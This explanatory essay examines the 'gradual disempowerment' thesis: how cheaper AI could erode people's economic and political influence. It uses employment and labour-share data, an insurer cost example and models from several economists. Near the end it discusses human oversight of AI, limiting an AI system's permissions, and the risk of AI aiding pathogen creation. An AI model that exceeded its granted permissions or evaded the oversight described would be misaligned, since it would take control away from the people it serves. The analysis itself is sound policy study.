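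Even a modest boost to research from AI would help with vaccines and software repairs. But more researchers would also make dangerous discoveries sooner, and an AI researcher works on whatever its owner pays for. Human inventors usually lived among the people whose problems they solved, and those people had money to spend because others needed their work.

### Why companies and states have needed people

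*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI removes the need for people, they could permanently lose control of their societies through many small replacements, without any AI system seizing power or turning hostile.

The argument starts from the claim that economies and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People maintain this partly by deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The less obvious reason is that neither an economy nor a state can run without people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. That spending depends on wages, which people earn because somebody needs their work.

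States have similarly depended on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse an order to shoot. "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al.) points to states that live off oil revenue as a partial preview. Their governments need less from citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

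If AI does the work better or more cheaply, employers and governments need people less. This also weakens the deliberate methods people use to control them. A strike, for example, achieves little if the employer can run without the strikers. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of that money lobbying against limits on it, so a loss of economic influence leads to a loss of political influence.

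Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than now, but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who warned that this could bring back Malthusian conditions, with AI systems as the population that multiplies.

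The account of why states came to serve people is plausible, but it probably overstates how much political influence depends on work. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, although it already had strong institutions and a working population that paid taxes. Neither example shows what would happen if a state needed almost nobody.

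### A company compares two prices

Suppose an insurer pays each claims handler $60,000 a year to settle 3,000 claims, or $20 a claim. An AI system that does the job equally well costs $80 a claim at first, and its cost halves every year.

| Year | AI cost per claim | Cheaper option | Salary at which a handler would cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80 | Handler | $240,000 |
| 1 | $40 | Handler | $120,000 |
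| 2 | $20 | Neither | $60,000 |
| 3 | $10 | AI | $30,000 |
| 4 | $5 | AI | $15,000 |

In the first two years the insurer has no reason to replace anyone. By the third, a rival that has switched to AI settles claims at half the cost. If the insurer keeps all 100 of its handlers, it pays $6 million a year for work that costs its rival $3 million, and it will probably lose customers.

Here the price signal works as Simon described. The insurer replaces an expensive input with a cheaper one and its customers pay less for insurance, but the input being replaced is people. Of the $6 million the insurer used to spend on handlers' wages, $3 million now goes to the AI supplier, and the insurer passes the other $3 million on to customers because of competition. The handlers lose the $6 million, less whatever they earn in their next jobs. If they paid a quarter of their wages in tax, the government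 loses $1.5 million and has to raise it elsewhere, perhaps from the AI supplier.

The handlers also lose some influence, because they can no longer go on strike or tell a newspaper that the insurer is rejecting valid claims. If most employers made the same choice, the government would come to depend on a few AI companies for revenue, and those companies could threaten to move abroad.

The outcome depends on whether AI replaces claims handlers or helps them. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies replace workers with AI as the relative cost changes. Cheaper AI reduces the demand for labour if the elasticity is above 1 and increases it if the elasticity is below 1. If AI did three-quarters of the work on each claim, the insurer would need as many handlers as before only if claims quadrupled. Such an increase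 is unlikely for insurance claims but quite possible for software, since people want far more software than they can afford.

### What the employment figures show

So far AI has not displaced workers on a large scale. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. The paper also cites research showing that nearly half of American workers were using AI, so AI can be widely used at work without mass layoffs.

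Young workers have done worse. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the jobs more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones, so employment in the exposed jobs is about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and pay hardly changed. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in jobs where AI mainly helps workers do their own tasks.

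Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim that AI caused the gap. Part of the gap predates ChatGPT, it shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. But it kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Other researchers have also found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute.

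A fall in junior hiring could matter more than its size suggests, because people learn to judge difficult cases in junior jobs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI helps workers only while experienced people check its work, and replaces them once companies automate the checking or stop doing it. If employers train fewer beginners now, they will have fewer people competent to check AI's work in ten years.

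These figures provide little evidence for or against gradual disempowerment, which would take much longer. Steady employment today also doesn't guarantee that later change will be gradual. In the model from *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), companies may replace workers little by little, but businesses run entirely by AI can also become cheap enough to drive out all-human ones at once. Unemployment could then rise slowly before it jumped.

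Labour's share of income would be a more useful measure than employment. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that this share fell from about 67% in American private business in 2000 to 58% in 2023. Most of that fall came before generative AI was in wide use, so AI can't be the main cause. Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how many major corporate decisions AI makes, since people could keep their jobs while losing control over the companies they work for.

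### Whether people will still have work to sell

Many economists expect people to move into new jobs, as they have before. *History Doesn't Repeat, But It Rhymes*, a 2025 post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, applies the lesson of the failed famine forecasts to AI. It argues that compilers and other tools made software cheaper to write, which increased demand for software and gave programmers more work.

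In a 2026 essay on Breaking Views NZ, the commentator Roger Partridge gives the example of bank tellers. Cash machines took over tellers' routine work but also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the United States had more tellers in 2010 than in 1980. Teller numbers have fallen since, as customers moved to banking by phone. Partridge expects people to spend more on carers, teachers, carpenters and chefs. He accepts that this adjustment is not automatic and that some people will suffer badly during it.

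He also mentions the exception, working horses, whose numbers in Britain fell from over a million to almost none. He says horses could not retrain, but retraining helps only if there is another job a person can do more cheaply than a machine. Earlier machines left plenty of those jobs because they could not think.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do every job given enough computing power. Wages stay above zero because a person who does a job saves valuable computing power. But no employer will pay a worker more than the AI would cost, so wages stop rising with the economy. If all the world's workers together could do as much as one unit of computing power, and AI had 99 units, workers would receive at most 1% of total income. With 999 units, their share would be at most 0.1%, even if their pay had not fallen.

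The economist Pascual Restrepo expects average wages to end up higher than before such AI existed, but his model assumes that the computing power needed for each job eventually stops falling. He also thinks people may keep some work that AI could do, such as hospitality or crafts, because the computing power is worth more elsewhere. Fortune (2026) quotes him suggesting that much of today's work "may never be automated". People could therefore be employed and fairly well paid while receiving a tiny share of total income, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment.

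### Tasks that only people can do

Restrepo's conclusion changes if some essential task always needs a person. Jones and Tonetti treat an economy as a chain of tasks in which slow ones hold back the rest. If AI did a set of tasks for free and in unlimited amounts, output would be multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where *s* is the share of GDP now spent on those tasks and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Software is about 2% of GDP, so with σ at 0.5, their main assumption, free software would raise output by only about 2%. Free cognitive work, at a third of GDP, would raise it by 50%. The result is sensitive to σ, since the gain is about 14% if σ is 0.25 but more than threefold if σ is 0.75.

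Jones and Tonetti also simulate three futures. If machines eventually do everything, owners of capital receive all income. If 3% of tasks always need a person, labour's share of income eventually rises towards 100%, because machines make everything else so cheap. If human tasks keep dwindling but never disappear, the split of income stays roughly as it is. Income per person is almost the same in all three for about 75 years, so for decades people could not tell from growth figures which future they were in. The simulations are preliminary, and they rely on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks companies automated in the past.

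The disagreement with Restrepo is therefore about whether any essential work will remain beyond AI. Jones and Tonetti suggest that calming a dementia patient at night or running a kindergarten might. Restrepo answers that with enough computing power an AI therapist could outperform any human, and he doubts that parents would refuse better treatment for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. He may be right about medicine, but people also value some services because a person provides them.

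Bottlenecks don't protect people from misuse in the same way. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that bottlenecks delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward. An economy needs all its essential parts to work, so an attacker can disrupt it by breaking just one, such as the financial system.

### Living off capital or the state

People could also live on income from shares in the companies that profit from AI. This already works for those who own a lot of shares, but the richest tenth of American households hold about nine-tenths of all household-owned shares. Wider ownership would spread the income further but might not preserve people's influence, because owners can fall behind when technology changes quickly. Kulveit and his co-authors cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution rich but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners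 also rely on a state to enforce their property rights.

Governments could instead tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. In the insurer's case, taxing the AI supplier and the customers a total of $3 million would replace half the handlers' lost wages. That could prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it leaves citizens dependent on a government that no longer depends on them. Someone living on a state payment cannot move to another state as easily as a dissatisfied worker can change employers.

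This is a good reason to protect elections and courts before people come to depend on such payments, but a weak reason to oppose the payments, since without them people would be poor as well as powerless. Voters could also put the payments into a constitution or a fund that ministers do not control. Kulveit and his co-authors themselves recommend taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that gives up the profits of automation may fall behind one that doesn't. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

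People might still notice and resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these scenarios for assuming that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment would give voters a strong reason to interrupt that progress, so the danger is greatest if people stay comfortable enough not to object until they have little influence left.

### Choosing a safer AI

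Buyers might also substitute one AI system for another, as refrigerator makers switched from CFCs to safer gases. But a company buying AI can compare price and performance much more easily than safety.

Even a well-informed buyer may not switch to a safer system. Suppose the safer system costs the insurer $12 a claim instead of $10, or $600,000 more a year, and that use of the riskier one by 10,000 such companies creates a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. That is an average loss of $10 billion a year, or $1 million for each company. If the risk fell in proportion to use, each switch would save the world an average of $1 million a year, but the insurer would pay the whole $600,000 and receive almost none of the benefit.

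Some customers pay extra for products that match their values, and a government could require the safer system for everything it buys. But partial substitution achieves less with AI than it did with CFCs, because every pound of CFCs replaced helped. If 99% of customers chose an AI system that refused to help make a pathogen, a terrorist could use the one that the other 1% bought. A developer can also run a dangerous system in its own laboratory without selling it. For these risks, independent testers would have to identify the dangerous systems, and governments would have to stop companies from building or supplying them.

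Buyers can more easily choose a system with fewer powers. An insurer's AI needs to read claims and draft decisions, but it does not need to run its own code or contact other computers. The insurer can check those permissions without knowing anything about the system's aims, and for routine claims it would lose little by restricting them. Restrictions make a system less useful when the customer is paying for speed and independence. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep close human oversight to lose out to competitors that don't, so voluntary restrictions will probably last longest where they least reduce the system's usefulness.
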